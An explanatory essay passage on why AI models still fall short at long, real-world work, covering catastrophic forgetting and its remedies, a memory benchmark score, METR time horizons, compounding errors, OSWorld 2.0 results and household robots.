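In task A, the model learns that one ticket with one voucher costs £2. Both weights start at zero, and training raises them equally until each is 1, which gives the right price. In task B, it learns that one ticket without a voucher costs £3. The number of vouchers is now 0, so *w*₂ has no effect on the error and training raises only *w*₁, to 3. The model gets task B right but now predicts £4 instead of £2 for a ticket with a voucher.

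Weights of 3 and −1 would have been right for both tasks, since the voucher takes £1 off. The model could represent both prices, but nothing in the data for task B showed that its answer to task A was getting worse.

A neural network trained on a new task can lose what it learned from an earlier one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to numbers and then to add two, and the second round of training soon erased what it had learned in the first. Large language models also lose earlier skills when developers train them further, as *DYNA* (2026) notes in a summary of the problem and its remedies.

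Applied to the cinema model, two of the main remedies give these results:

| Training | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Ticket with voucher (£2) | Ticket alone (£3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A only | 1 | 1 | £2 | £1 |
| Then task B only | 3 | 1 | £4 | £3 |
| Task B, replaying task A | 3 | −1 | £2 | £3 |
| Task B, protecting the weights | 2 | 1 | £3 | £2 |

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. It works perfectly here, but a model that has learned from trillions of tokens can replay only a small sample of them, and it may still get worse at whatever the sample leaves out. Outsiders who adapt a model often don't have its original training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) examines a workaround in which the model generates its own practice material.

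Protecting the weights means penalizing changes to those that mattered for the old task. In elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, the training procedure reduces:

error on B + *λ* · Σ *F*ᵢ · (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

Here *w*ᵢ* is the weight's value after task A, *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance for that task, and *λ* sets how strongly the weights are protected. With *λ* and both *F*s equal to 1, the cinema model ends up £1 wrong on both tasks. The penalty treats each weight separately, so training misses the solution in which one weight rises and the other falls to compensate. In a large network, many weights matter for many tasks, and protecting them all leaves little freedom to learn.

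Developers can also freeze the old weights and add a small new set for each task. This preserves the old answers, but the system needs a way to choose which set to use, and training one set doesn't improve the others. For example, a cinema model with one set for customers with vouchers and another for everybody else couldn't learn what a voucher is worth, because neither set is trained on both groups.

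In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues tested a more selective version of this idea. They gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and updated only those that new facts activated much more than ordinary text did. When they taught the model new facts by changing all its weights, its score on an older set of general questions fell by 89 per cent. Adding a small set of trainable weights reduced the loss to 71 per cent, and the selective method reduced it to 11 per cent, although the model learned the new facts equally well each time. An 11 per cent loss after one round of learning would still be serious for a system that had to learn every day. The experiment also dealt only with facts, which are easier to keep separate than skills.

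Some researchers have reported that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on example answers. They think this is because the model practises on its own outputs and so stays closer to its earlier behaviour. But the title of *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests that models trained this way still forget.

The simplest remedy is to leave the weights unchanged and write new information down outside the model. *DYNA* stores it in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Since the weights don't change, the model can't forget anything it learned in training. But the software has to find the right fact when it's needed, which is the old problem of relevance again. For example, a search for "birthday cake" may not find a note that a colleague is allergic to nuts. Notes also don't store what people can't put into words very well, such as the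 feel for a late payer that the new employee had after a month.

### Why GPT-5 scored zero for memory

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 none of the 10 points for long-term memory storage, which measures whether a model can keep new information from one session to the next. Four of the points are for linking things together, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. An examiner might introduce several fictional people and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, ask which of them is the botanist. Other examples involve a named cipher that the examiner teaches the model, and a user's request to always use the Oxford comma, which the model should follow a week later without a reminder.

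The examiner has to ask the questions in a new session with external tools switched off. Otherwise the model could read the answers in its input, which would test its working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and retrieval from files as "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. They think a proper solution might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

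Products that save memories don't meet this standard. ChatGPT had been able to save notes about its users since 2024, but GPT-5 still scored zero in 2025. Products from 2026 that work the same way would presumably score zero too. A product that safely updated its weights for each user could score higher.

The rule is reasonable in one respect, since people don't take memory tests with a notebook in hand. But customers buy the whole product, and ARC Prize now counts scores from harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning. If an assistant reliably brings up last week's grocery list, it makes little practical difference whether the list was stored in the weights or in a file. The zero therefore understates what these products can remember.

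A language model with a good system for saving and retrieving notes can look up what happened yesterday, but practising a task yesterday does not make it better at that task today, except through the instructions it saved. Henry Molaison, a patient who lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, had almost the opposite condition. He got better at drawing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although each time he had no memory of having practised.

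### How long a task can a model finish?

Models can also fail within a single session, and they fail more often on longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this by giving models more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It mostly pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. At the 80% horizon, it should succeed four times out of five. The model itself usually takes several times less time than these human figures.

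To find the horizons, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. It is equivalent to:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about 11 times shorter. These figures give a *k* of about 0.58. If the same curve held for higher success rates, the horizon would be about 2 minutes at 95% and 7 seconds at 99%.

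The last two numbers are only rough estimates. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require a great many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

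METR calls 50% horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that the best models fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between two people could more than double or halve the horizons. But the trend is much better established than any single figure, because the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

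Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that METR's graph of 50 per cent success does not measure reliable performance and covers only software. He is right that few employers would keep a programmer who failed half the time. But METR also publishes a time horizon for 80 per cent success, which has grown at a similar rate.

METR points out a limitation related to memory. Its tasks are self-contained, so they measure what someone without background knowledge, such as a new hire, could do in the time. An experienced employee could do the equivalent work at her own firm much faster. The comparison therefore makes the model look better than it would against someone who had learned on the job.

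### From test tasks to real work

Companies have begun to report how well their models do their researchers' work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents (models that work through a task with tools) completed an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

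Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used these figures and similar ones from Google to estimate an 80% horizon for real work. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than he would expect from METR's benchmark. Part of this gap arises because insiders work faster than METR's testers, perhaps ten times faster, which would leave a gap of three or four times. The OpenAI figure is only approximate because it includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks.

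METR has tried to make its tests more like real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR had models design new tests for AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

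### Small errors over many steps

Small errors add up in long pieces of work, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, with no chance to correct a mistake, the chance of getting through 100 steps is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete a 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time would do about as well if it caught and repaired nine out of ten of its errors.

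Random slips can't be the whole explanation. METR had GPT-5 attempt tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours several times each. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If slips were the only cause of failure, it would have had mixed results on every task of a given length. Checking for slips would help with the mixed third. The tasks it always failed probably required something it couldn't do, and trying again didn't teach it how.

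### Ordinary computer work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests longer pieces of office and technical work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must claim expenses through an old-fashioned website. It has to read a guide, find the right amount among untidy receipts, match orders with bank records and search an earlier report for employee details. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

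The benchmark has two scores. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent meets, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The full-completion score counts only tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint. An agent that missed one checkpoint in every task could therefore have a partial score of 96 per cent and a full-completion score of zero.

The best agent in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8 per cent. The same model scored 83.5 per cent on an updated version of the first OSWorld, whose tasks took people about two minutes. On the longer tasks, agents lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Claude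 Opus 4.8 seldom failed these tasks because it clicked the wrong button or wrote bad code.

These results date from June 2026, and OpenAI later reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society repeats that figure without saying whether it is the full-completion rate or the partial score. If it is the full-completion rate, the rate more than tripled within months. If it is the partial score, the score rose from 54.8 to 72.6, and Astra may still get something wrong in most tasks. The tasks could also differ, since *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, reports results on 82 of the 108 tasks, from a version released in August.

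### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Homes are a harder test of the same weaknesses, because every kitchen is different and some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence had wheeled, two-armed robots running a model called π0.5 tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. The robots could put dishes in a sink or make a bed. After training on data from about 100 locations, they did nearly as well as robots trained on data from the test homes. They still made frequent mistakes in choosing what to do next and in carrying out the movements.

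That November, the company described a version that also learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the robots' output more than doubled and their failures fell by roughly half. The robots did learn from experience, but engineers collected the attempts and ran the training for each task, so the result doesn't show that a robot could get better at running a family's kitchen by itself. Both results are also too old to show what the best robots could do by late 2026.

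### Separate gaps or one missing ability?

One view is that these are separate engineering problems. Better notes and longer inputs would solve the memory problem, more training would reduce slips, and developers would teach agents to check their work. The trends support this view. METR's horizons have doubled every few months, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, even though nobody has solved catastrophic forgetting. Many jobs also consist of tasks that a well-instructed newcomer could do, which don't require an agent to have lasting memory.

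The other view is that these failures all happen because the models don't learn from experience once they are in use. Hendrycks and colleagues call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. People become reliable at a job largely by making mistakes and not repeating them. A model with fixed weights will tend to repeat its mistakes, just as KataGo kept losing to the ring attack until its developers retrained it. A note can prevent a particular mistake, but somebody has to recognize it first, and the note has to be general enough to cover the next case.

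The second view explains memory well but reliability only in part. Many of the failures in OSWorld 2.0 happened within a single session, when the forgotten instruction was still in the model's input, so lasting memory would not have helped. Developers also train the next version of a model on the mistakes of the last, so the product improves from year to year even if no single model does. This process is much slower than a person's learning, and it improves performance only on the tasks that the developers chose to work on.

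A direct test of continual learning would be to give an agent the same job for a month, let it keep notes, and compare its last week with its first. If it became faster and made fewer mistakes at anything like the rate of a new employee, it would hardly matter that its weights had stayed the same. If it improved only where it had written an explicit instruction, better note-taking would probably not be enough for continual learning.
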